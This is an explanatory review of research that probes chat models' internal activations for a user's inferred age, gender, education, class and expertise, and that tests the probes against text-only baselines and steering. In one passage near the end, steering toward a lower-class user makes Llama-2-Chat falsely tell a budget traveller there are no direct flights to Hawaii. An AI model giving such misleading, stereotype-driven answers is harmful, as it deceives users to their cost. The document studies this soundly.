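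That finding may have nothing to do with an author. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained similar probes on trivia questions, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would correctly answer questions about cities and famous people's birth years, but failed on mathematical word problems. Some models answered "I don't know" without being prompted to, and this correlated strongly with the probe's score. The researchers conclude that the direction captures the model's confidence in its own answer. Another possible explanation is the question's difficulty, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes on a model's activations before it answers can predict how hard people find a question.

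A better test of the persona hypothesis would keep the questions the same and change only the apparent author. TruthfulQA had already reported a similar experiment, which Andreas describes. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. When the prompt contained conspiracy theories, the share fell below 20%. This fits the hypothesis, but the first prompt also described the professor as wanting to answer truthfully, so the model may have followed this as an instruction.

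Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not improve it. A shared persona would explain why the training carried over to new subjects. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the model could also have picked up a simpler habit of answering "no", which is often correct on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

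Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with invented arithmetic, in which the researchers controlled all the training data. Each line named a source and gave an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. If the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful source writes 5 and an untruthful one writes 1.

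The researchers trained small transformers on two kinds of data. In one, sources A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C and D at most 20% of the time. In the other, each source was truthful about a different set of operators, so no source was reliable in general. The researchers then tested whether a probe could predict if a transformer's next answer would be true, using operators that had not appeared in the probe's own training. The probe did better when the transformer's training data contained generally reliable sources, and its results varied widely when it didn't.

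In a further test, the networks were given examples of some new sources using only three of the four operators. When the training data contained a truthful persona, the network predicted that a source that had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth, and that a consistently untruthful source would remain untruthful. Without such a persona, the network tended to give false answers for the most truthful of the new sources, because the most similar source in its training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

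A summary of the current text can't explain this result, because only the source's name indicates which answer to expect in a new equation. The network must have learned something about the source that carries over to a new subject. But this is easier than it would be in ordinary text, because the experiment names the source, while a model reading ordinary text has to infer it from the writing. Because "true" was a random label, the network learned which sources agree with each other, not what is true.

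Additional probes could decode both the true and the false answer from the last layer, whichever source the equation named, and far more accurately than the answer to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues infer that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the source. Like Maia-2, the network contains the information for a better answer even when it gives a worse one.

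### Age, gender and mood

Researchers had also probed for personal attributes in ordinary prose before chatbots became common. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of networks that learn by filling in missing words. They averaged each network's activations over a text and trained a small classifier to predict from the averages the author's gender or, for product reviews, whether the author was under 35 or over 45. The input contained no request to guess anything about the author.

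How well this worked depended heavily on the type of text. For gender, the large version of RoBERTa gave an F1 score of 81% on Facebook posts by public figures, but only 57% on posts by members of Congress, whose writing is more formal. Increasing the training text from 1 million to 1 billion words raised scores by about 5 points on average, and increasing it to 30 billion added another 8.6. The information was spread across many layers, unlike the information about grammar that Lauscher and colleagues used for comparison.

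Lauscher and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changed the networks' predictions, so their results show only that age and gender can be decoded to some degree. A statistic about word choice could be enough to decode them. In Laubrock's German texts, for instance, a classifier that used only short word sequences, with no language model, also separated human from AI writing well.

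Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, tested HaRT, a network designed to represent authors. HaRT keeps a separate vector for the author and updates it as it reads more of that person's writing. The researchers used essays by 300 people to predict the writers' own reports of how positive and energetic they felt, and their levels of empathy and distress. For each person's average level, predictions from the author vector had a mean correlation of 0.38 with the actual values, compared with 0.60 for predictions from a plain average of HaRT's token vectors.

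The author vector may still have helped indirectly, because HaRT uses it when computing the token vectors. The average of GPT-2's token vectors, which are computed without an author vector, reached 0.53. But the average reached only 0.49 in a version of HaRT that Soni and colleagues trained further on one essay at a time, so any benefit was not consistent.

The choice of token made a larger difference. Reading GPT-2's activations only at each essay's last token, instead of averaging over all its tokens, reduced the correlation from 0.53 to 0.32. A poor result from a probe may therefore mean only that the researcher read the activations in the wrong place.

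## Can a user's age, gender, education and class be read from a chat model's activations?

The probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that Viégas and Wattenberg cited came from a 2024 study by their group at Harvard. The group looked for a model of the user inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta with 13 billion parameters.

### Probes trained on role-played users

Training such probes requires many conversations with people whose attributes are known. Little real data of this kind existed, so the group had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or class. This produced 13,900 conversations, with 2,900 to 4,500 for each attribute. The group then used GPT-4 to check the labels. This can show that the intended role is recognisable, but not that real people of that age or class write that way.

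The group first included non-binary as a third gender category, but dropped it because the generated conversations and the probes trained on them had many problems, such as confusing non-binary identity with sexual orientation. As a result, the gender probe classifies every user as male or female.

To the end of each conversation, the researchers added the start of an assistant reply, "I think the age of this user is", replacing "age" when they were testing another attribute. They recorded the residual stream at the last token. The next word should be an age, so the activations there are likely to contain whatever the network has computed about the user's age.

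For each category, such as "adolescent", the researchers fitted a one-versus-rest logistic probe, which separates users in that category from all the others. The prediction is the category whose probe gives the highest probability. They fitted probes at each layer, and accuracy was generally higher in the deeper layers. The table gives the accuracy on conversations held out from training.

| Attribute | Categories | Random guessing | Reading probe |
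|---|---|---|---|
| Age | child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 25% | 98% |
| Gender | female, male | 50% | 94% |
| Education | some education, high school, college or more | 33% | 96% |
| Class | lower, middle, upper | 33% | 97% |

The group called these reading probes. They also trained control probes at the last token of the user's own message, without the added sentence. The control probes predicted the attributes with 91% to 96% accuracy and worked better than the reading probes for steering.

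The control probes are slightly less accurate, but they are better evidence of what a network infers without being asked, because their input contains no question about the user. Garg found that word counts alone predict these labels almost as well, so neither set of figures shows how much the network itself contributes.

### Accuracy on real people

The Harvard group also ran the probes while 19 people chatted with the model. Accuracy rose as the conversations went on, averaging 78% across age, gender and education after six turns. Over all turns, it was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. With so few participants, two or three unusual people could account for much of that gap.

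A larger test covered only gender. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied probes trained on role-played conversations to Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. Without further training, the probes were right for 89.5% of them. This is good evidence that the gender probe learned a pattern that also holds in human writing, though the evidence would be weaker if most of the commenters were of one gender. Chen and colleagues also found directions for all four attributes in several other open chat models.

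Probes did much worse in the largest test on real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries and 26,521 by people in India and the United States, all of whom had reported their own attributes. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them only on people who were not in the training data. The probes generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, but the best F1 scores were only about 40% when averaged over all categories of an attribute, and about 70% for two groups of equal size. The probes did best on the user's proficiency in English.

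These conversations contained less evidence about the users than role-played ones. In the larger collection, three quarters began with a ready-made opening prompt, such as a request for cafes in Pondicherry. But a chat model told to play an older adult is likely to put signs of age into its messages. Neplenbroek and colleagues also read the activations only at the last token, without adding a sentence about the user, which may have lowered the scores.

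Asking a model directly did not work well on these conversations either. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to choose a category for each attribute in the 75-country collection. It did better than always picking the most common category on only two of the seven attributes, gender (59% against 50%) and English proficiency (70% against 59%). On education it scored 33%, against 60% for always picking the most common category.

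*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about artificial training data. The researchers trained probes on messages that began with an explicit cue to the user's attributes. These probes had F1 scores of 98% or 99% on similar messages but only 39% to 43% on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 70% to 72%.

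Holmov and colleagues took their labels from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, while Neplenbroek and colleagues used what people had reported about themselves. Scores were higher for the model's answers, which suggests that its activations predict those answers better than they predict the user's real attributes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, conversations and attributes.

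### Which cues change the estimate

A forum post from August 2026 describes an experiment on what makes these probes change their output. Its author started with 48 neutral messages on everyday subjects such as travel, cooking and money, and used Claude to help make 520 pairs of messages that each differed in only one feature. The author ran both messages in each pair through Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model, and compared the outputs of probes modelled on the Harvard group's.

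The table shows how often some of the edits changed the category that the probe predicted.

| Edit | Attribute | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one emoji | Gender | 15%, always from male to female |
| Adding one emoji | Class | 25% |
| Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" | Class | 6 of 10 |
| Adding a budget term such as "cheapest" | Class | 1 of 16 |
| Using only lower case, or no punctuation | Education | 7%, downward |
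| Adding typing errors | Education | 8%, downward with one exception |

More complex grammar raised the education estimate and was the strongest cue to education, slightly stronger than explicit statements about the user. Changing American spelling to British, or "I'm" to "I am", had almost no effect on the estimate of any attribute.

An emoji had a larger effect on the gender estimate than any other edit. It shifted the probe's logit, the weighted sum that the probe converts into a probability, by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. Moving the emoji from the end of the message to the middle preserved 89% of the shift, so most of the effect did not depend on the emoji being next to the token where the probe reads.

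The author used activation patching to find where in the network the cues have their effect, copying activations from one version of a message into the network's run on the other version and measuring how much of the difference in the probe's output remained. In the early layers, the difference was mostly in the activations at the edited words. In later layers, it spread to the other tokens and finally to the last one. This shift happened at a median of around layer 16 of 28 for emoji and explicit statements about the user, and around layer 6 for contractions and formality.

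The results were similar in three other models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The author trained new probes for each and repeated all 520 comparisons. When ranked by strength, the effects came in a similar order to those in the first model, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. Their sizes varied more. For example, emoji affected the gender estimate less than half as strongly in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B as in the first model.

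This work, by one author, tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on conversations of one message each. The agreement between models may partly reflect how the probes were trained. If all four sets of probes learned from the same role-played conversations, they would have learned the same habits of the models that wrote those conversations. The experiment shows which cues change a probe's output, but not whether those cues are good evidence about real people.

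### The male default

In the same experiment, the gender probe gave a 94% probability of "male" for a neutral question. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, while "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 50%. The two phrases had equally strong effects when measured in logits. The neutral question scores ln(0.94/0.06) ≈ 2.75, the first phrase adds about 2.75, and the second subtracts about 2.75.

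The starting point also explains why one emoji seldom changes the prediction. Subtracting the average shift of 0.62 from 2.75 leaves 2.13, which still corresponds to an 89% probability of "male". The prediction changes only if the message starts closer to even odds or the emoji has an unusually large effect.

The probe gave "My husband and I" a 97% probability of "male", higher than for the neutral question or "My wife and I" (95%). This is hard to explain as an estimate of the user's gender, and the probe may have responded to the male word "husband". The author cautioned that these were single phrases, and reported that in other tests all the probes except the one for mood appeared to follow the user.

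The default may come partly from the probe rather than the network. A probe with two categories has to favour one of them even when a message contains no evidence, and a short neutral question is unlike the conversations in the training data. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reuses the Harvard group's added sentence but gives each probe an extra "no information" category, so the probe need not choose a gender when it has no evidence.

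But other methods also find a male default. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6 about users, it chose "male" too often, along with "18–34 years old" and "native speaker". Holmov and colleagues averaged the user representations from each of three models over many conversations and decoded the averages. In all three models, the average user was male, European and middle-income, though the probes predicted none of these attributes with high confidence. Holmov and colleagues suggest this default reflects the conversations they used.

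A male default would make a gender probe more accurate for men than for women early in a conversation, when there is little evidence of the user's gender. This may have contributed to the gap between men and women in the Harvard group's user study. According to the forum post, the group had found the same asymmetry in Llama-2, even in longer conversations.

### Larger models and other attributes

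In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes for gender, race and class on four models with up to 24 billion parameters. In the 2,500 training prompts, the user stated their own attributes outright and also mentioned someone with different ones, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so a probe had to identify which attributes were the user's to do well. In the three largest models, the probes had AUC scores above 0.98. For class, this means that the probe ranked a randomly chosen rich user above a randomly chosen poor one more than 98% of the time.

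Success is unsurprising when the prompt contains the answer, so the probes' results on prompts that gave only a name are more informative. In Magistral, the largest model, the probes distinguished typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. None of their training prompts used a name as a cue, so the network must encode a woman's name and the statement "I'm a woman" in similar ways.

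Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested whether a user's expertise can be read from activations. They had Llama-3.3-70B hold 28 conversations with itself about planning research, with each side playing a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor without stating credentials. Just before each turn, they probed the activations for the other speaker's level. Accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80, compared with 25% for chance and 32% for a classifier that used surface features of the text. By layer 40 it had fallen almost to chance. The Harvard group's probes of Llama-2 did better in deeper layers, so the best layer to probe may depend on the network and the attribute.

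The peak probably overstates the accuracy, because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and turn, tested on only 28 conversations. Okamoto and Sarti also note that the same model wrote and processed the text, so the probe may partly reflect recognition of the model's own patterns.

A smaller project, also posted on a forum, tested whether a probe could detect a user's skill in Python. Its author trained the probe on Gemma-2-9B with 400 messages that ChatGPT had written in the style of novices or experts. The probe classified 88% of new messages correctly, but it also classified a message containing only punctuation as an expert's with complete confidence. It worked poorly in longer chats, where its output could jump from novice to expert after one follow-up message. The chat model itself kept calling the user a novice when asked after each of four increasingly expert messages.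 The probe seems to have measured how expert the latest message sounded, while the model's answers depended on the whole conversation.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, obtained an expertise direction by subtracting the average activations for statements of inexperience, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", from those for statements of long experience. They then measured how far the activations pointed in this direction when users asked questions about 20 professions. Users who said they worked in the relevant profession nearly always scored higher than users in unrelated professions. In most models, users who mentioned a college education also scored higher. Income, gender and race also changed the scores, but the effects varied by model, and one summary of the results describes the gender and race differences as not significant.

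Models may represent a user's expertise along more than one direction. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that models encode a user's knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs in separate subspaces, each with several dimensions. A probe that reads a single direction would capture only part of such a subspace.

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) studies academic text that models produce under a persona. This setting is more like the prompts that named a lawmaker than a chat in which the model has to infer where a user is from.

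The clearest warning about probing for new attributes comes from work on foreign-language proficiency. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. It studied embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, rather than chat models. The probes' scores measured agreement, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, and penalised large errors more than small ones. The probes averaged 0.59 when training and test essays came from the same collections, which was 0.14 better than a classifier using only the lengths of essays, sentences and words. The average fell to 0.38, and the advantage over the simple classifier to 0.04, when the test essays came from a collection absent from the training data. The probes had mostly learned features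 of particular collections, such as their topics and exam tasks.

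## Does an accurate probe prove that the model has a picture of its user?

The Harvard group's reading probes identified the age, gender, education and class of role-played users with 94% to 98% accuracy. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents this as evidence that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. But a probe's accuracy also depends on the probe, the text and the source of the labels, and any of these can produce a high score without a user model.

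### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn to predict an attribute from activations that record little more than which words the text contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

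| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer also memorised most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object that this control task gives a word the same label every time it appears. In real language, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy in the control task is simply to memorise each word's label, which makes the task quite unlike real language.

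Most probes for user attributes are linear, so they are less prone to memorising labels. Researchers also test them on new conversations, where memorised labels don't help. Such probes therefore easily pass a common check, which is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and see whether its accuracy drops. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10.6% after training on shuffled labels. However, a classifier that used only the words of the text reached 54.6%.

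### How much the wording gives away

Garg made the same comparison for the Harvard group's conversations. The text-only classifier used counts of words, word pairs and two- to four-character strings, without a language model.

| Attribute | Text-only classifier (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% (97–99%) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% (89–94%) | 94% | 91% |
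| Education | 97% (96–98%) | 96% | 93% |
| Class | 96% (95–98%) | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scored within the text-only classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored lower than the classifier. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because Chen and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever layer did best on the test conversations.

Garg proposes reading any probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well a restricted description of the input, such as its word counts, predicts the attribute. The ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. For a numerical target *T* and a restricted description *O*, the floor is the share of the variance in *T* that the best possible predictor could explain from *O*:

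floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling has the same formula, with the full input in place of *O*. The gap between the two is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy in place of explained variance and sets the ceiling to 1, since nobody knows the true ceiling. The gender reading probe then recovers (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25 of the headroom (Garg's unrounded figures give 0.27). This share is very unstable because the test set had 480 conversations, so the two-point difference amounts to about ten of them. If the true floor were 0.94, at the top of its interval, the share would be zero, and at 0.89 it would be about 45%. Garg therefore compares the raw scores for these probes.

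The classifier did almost as well with only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote. This is unsurprising, since the prompt for male users, for example, told the generating model to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender. *Reading Between the Prompts* points out that these conversations convey the user's attributes mostly through the generating model's own stereotypes. The label "female" therefore roughly means what GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat writes when told to play a woman.

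When GPT-4 guessed the role-played users' ages, it agreed with the intended label for only 88% of conversations, mostly because it confused children with adolescents and adults with older adults. The probe and the word-count classifier both reached 98%. They were trained on thousands of labelled examples generated by the same two models, so they may have learned where those models draw the line between age groups.

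Garg also trained the text-only classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy was 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for class, and Garg concludes that some of the clues come from the generating model's style. The results for age and class support this, because classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 93% and 97%. For gender, they reached only 77%, one point more than the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, so Llama-2-Chat's conversations seem to have contained weaker clues to gender.

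Garg concludes that the scores cannot establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. When the wording nearly gives the answer away, a probe could be equally accurate on a network with a detailed user model and on one with none.

A low score can be just as ambiguous. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the total weight that the studies should receive. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the right weights. The share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score doesn't show that the representation had become worse.

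Neplenbroek and colleagues' weak results on real conversations may have a similar explanation. In role-played conversations, the baseline is so high that a probe has little room to beat it. Ordinary conversations reveal less about the user, which may limit how accurate any probe can be and so leave little room for improvement there too.

### Does rising accuracy with depth help?

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection that their probes were only detecting the wording of the text. Accuracy generally increased in deeper layers, and they took this to suggest that the probes were detecting more than the wording.

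The way they read the activations weakens this argument. The reading probes use only the vector at "is", the last word of the added sentence. Before the first layer, this vector encodes only that word, so it is the same for every user and a probe can only guess. Information about the conversation reaches this position only through attention, over successive layers. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if attention carried over only traces of revealing words. In the forum experiment, the effects of emoji and other cues spread to the last token in this way.

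Comparing layers by accuracy can mislead in other ways too. A linear probe for parts of speech did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but Hewitt and Liang found that it was much more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer scored higher because individual words are easier to recognise there. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the input word's identity is easiest to decode in the earliest layers but does not fade steadily after that. It warns against assuming a smooth progression from words to meaning.

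Comparing a probe's accuracy with what the text alone allows is more informative than knowing which layer the probe works best in. Even at their best layer, the Harvard group's probes did no better than a text-only baseline. Although Okamoto and Sarti's expertise probe did best in an early layer, it far outperformed their surface-feature classifier there. They tested it on only 28 conversations, however.

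### Claims that survive the comparison

The text does not explain every probe result. Garg applied the same method to several well-known claims about what language models represent.

| What the probe predicts | Text-only floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello board, as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
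| Othello board, as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |

The scores for places are shares of variance explained by linear probes on Llama-2-70B, and the other scores are accuracies. You can tell a good deal about where in the world a place is from the spelling of its name, but the probes did much better than spelling alone. Within New York City they did not do much better, since many names there contain a borough or a street number.

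In the board game Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on sequences of moves. Garg's baseline used a record of who placed each disc and when, but did not work out any flips. A linear probe of the model's activations was less accurate than this baseline when it classified squares as black, white or empty. It was almost perfect when the categories were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. Garg also fitted linear probes to the record and the activations together. Compared with using the record alone, this improved accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs", but not at all for black and white.

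The difference arises because the players take turns, so a disc that is "mine" on one move is "theirs" on the next, unless it flips. A linear probe for the disc's colour would have to reverse its reading every turn, which a weighted sum cannot do.

A probe may therefore score below the floor because its categories differ from the network's, even if the network encodes the relevant information. This could also happen when probing for facts about users. For example, a network might encode how much explanation someone needs but not which of three levels of schooling they completed.

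The result on true statements depends on transfer between subjects. Some of the training statements compared numbers, and their truth could be predicted almost perfectly from their wording, with floors of 97% and 99%. A text-only classifier trained on these comparisons did no better than chance on translations, while the activation probe was right 97% of the time. The probe therefore could not have been relying on the wording of number comparisons.

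Results for other properties of text fall in between. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) studied the level of thinking a question demands, from recall to more complex tasks. Probes scored 90% and word counts 73%, so the probes closed about 63% of the gap between word counts and a perfect score. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, a classifier that used only the text came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes for sycophantic answers from Gemma.

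Among probes for user attributes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's gender probes come closest to the test on true statements, because they were trained on users' stated gender but also worked on first names. A word counter trained on the same prompts would have had almost no evidence for classifying the names, so the link between name and gender must come from the network. But that link is a fact about names, and applying it to a user does not require anything specific to that person.

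### From stated cues to natural conversations

The transfer test by Holmov and colleagues had a much less encouraging result. They created messages with stated cues by combining a sentence about the user with an unrelated task. For example, a low-income user says that they don't have much money and then asks why people must file tax returns. They wrote four sentences for each value of 13 attributes and paired them with 100 tasks. They then trained one set of probes on these messages and another on natural conversations, and tested each set on both kinds of data.

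| Model | Stated to stated | Stated to natural | Natural to natural | Natural to stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The numbers are F1 scores averaged over the attributes, and "stated to natural" means the probe was trained on stated cues and tested on natural conversations. Chance is about 0.34, so these probes were almost useless on natural conversations. AUC, which doesn't depend on where the cut-off between categories is placed, was only about 0.66, where chance is 0.5, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't explain the failure.

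The near-perfect scores on stated cues are weak evidence that the model has a picture of its user. The test messages contained new tasks but reused the four training sentences for each value, so a probe could score well just by recognising those sentences. *Reading Between the Prompts*, whose method Holmov and colleagues imitated, had similarly reported 100% accuracy on introductions that either stated the user's group or gave no information.

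Holmov and colleagues conclude that a stated cue can produce a different representation from the one that forms in natural conversation. However, probes trained on natural conversations did fairly well on stated cues (last column of the table), which suggests that the two representations overlap. The probes trained on stated cues may have learned features specific to their training sentences and missed what the two kinds of message have in common.

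Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. The labels for stated cues came from what the user said, while those for natural conversations were the model's own answers about the user, so the type of label changed along with the type of text. The "natural" collection also combined about 27,000 real conversations with about 31,000 adversarial prompts, which the researchers added to cover hostile users and others who are rare in ordinary chats.

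The Harvard group's later gender probes did transfer. They were trained on role-played users and also worked well on Reddit comments. Gender may transfer more easily than the average of the 13 attributes, which included trust in AI and preferred kinds of evidence. Role-played conversations also contain more varied clues than four fixed sentences.

### Information the model does not use

Even a probe that predicts user attributes clearly better than the text alone may be detecting information that has no effect on the model's answers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier work on user attributes, including the Harvard group's probes.

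*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that a probe can rely on features that have much less effect on the model's answers than others do. It splits a model's activations into many features, then ranks them separately by how much a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "true" and "false". Removing features that ranked highly on both lists reversed the model's answers far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

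A model can also use information that a probe has trouble reading. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the network's count, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately, but changing the activations it read had little effect on the network's answer.

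A failed intervention does not prove that the model lacks a picture of its user, either. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) probes Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. Earlier research had already found a direction that changes the model's answers about these, so if a probe's direction fails to change them, the problem must be with the probe. The paper finds that probes trained without regularization, a penalty on large weights, tend to rely on features that work poorly for interventions.

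### What a sound test would need

A convincing test would use messages from real people who had reported their own attributes, and would keep the people in the test data out of the training data, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did. It would also assign topics at random. In one of their collections, people mostly chose their own topics, and younger users talked more about job searches and women more about recipes. A probe could therefore predict age or gender to some extent from the topic alone.

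The training and test messages should also reveal the attribute in different ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues to the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways. The cues vary in how strongly they suggest the group, and they come with other features of language. A probe trained on names and tested on dialect, or the reverse, could succeed only by relying on something the two share.

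Some test messages should contain misleading clues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 deceptively worded requests to test probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. The probes were right 79% of the time, and three text-based classifiers about 62%. A similar test of user probes would use messages whose vocabulary suggests one group while the facts in them point to another.

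Researchers could use matched pairs to separate the attribute from everything else in a conversation. Yan and colleagues built pairs of dialogues with the same sequence of topics, where one version contained cues to the user's group and the other had neutral filler instead. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, so they could still reflect its stereotypes, and it would be better to have people write them. Some pairs should attach the cue to someone other than the user, as Viégas and Wattenberg did with expensive cars.

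The researchers would then need to run text-only classifiers on the same training and test messages as the probe. Garg recommends deciding what information these baselines may use before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several baselines of increasing strength when there is no obvious choice. The researchers should also score the probe against both the users' real attributes and the model's own answers about them.

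Such a test can be small if it is hard to infer the user's traits from wording alone. Suppose wording alone gives a floor of 60% accuracy. With 480 test messages, as in the Harvard group's gender data, the margin of error on that floor is about four points either way, so a probe that scored 75% would be clearly above it. If the floor were 92%, even a perfect probe could gain only eight points.

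## Do answers change when the internal estimate of the user is changed?

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads from its activations by changing those activations and checking whether the answers change. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-2-Chat, shifting its activations towards one category of user, such as "older adult", while it generated an answer.

### Steering with the probes' weights

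Moving activations along a probe's weight vector raises the probe's estimate. Chen and colleagues took the steering vector from a probe's weights and set the strength α to 8. For every new token of the reply, they added the vector at the latest token in each of layers 20 to 29. They had chosen the layers and strength by trying them on a few separate questions.

For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite categories: older adult or adolescent, female or male, college or some schooling, upper or lower class. The researchers then asked GPT-4 which answer was "more targeted" to, say, a female user, and counted the pair as a success if its choice matched the steering.

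| Attribute | Control probe | Reading probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Class | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The control probes steered better than the reading probes, although they were worse at reading. On Reddit comments by people of known gender, the 2024 reading probe had a balanced accuracy (which gives men and women equal weight) of 85%, compared with 70% for the control probe. Garg's comparison with word counts does not weaken the steering results, because it does not test whether a model uses information.

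Some of the changes were substantial. When a user living in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii, the model without steering suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered towards a lower-class user, it falsely claimed that there were no direct flights. A user on a budget who believed this would have no reason to compare prices. Steering towards an upper-class user made the model recommend more expensive cars and New York apartments, and the prices rose with the strength of the steering.

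### What 30 forced choices can show

If GPT-4 had guessed, it would have been right about 15 times out of 30. The lowest score in the table is 24, which it would have reached by guessing only about once in 1,400 attempts, so guessing can't explain the results. For any single attribute, the two kinds of probe differ by at most four questions, which could be luck. Over all 120 questions, the control probes succeeded 117 times and the reading probes 105 times, a gap that luck is unlikely to explain.

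But guessing is a weak baseline. Suppose one random vector makes every answer more formal and another makes every answer more casual. GPT-4 might then match the formal answers to the older adult every time, and the pair would score close to 30 or close to 0, depending on which vector was labeled "older adult". All 30 results would have the same cause, so treating them as 30 coin flips overstates the evidence. Even if random vectors always had such consistent effects, they would get all four attributes right only about once in 16 attempts. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe with each other, but not with random vectors of the same length.

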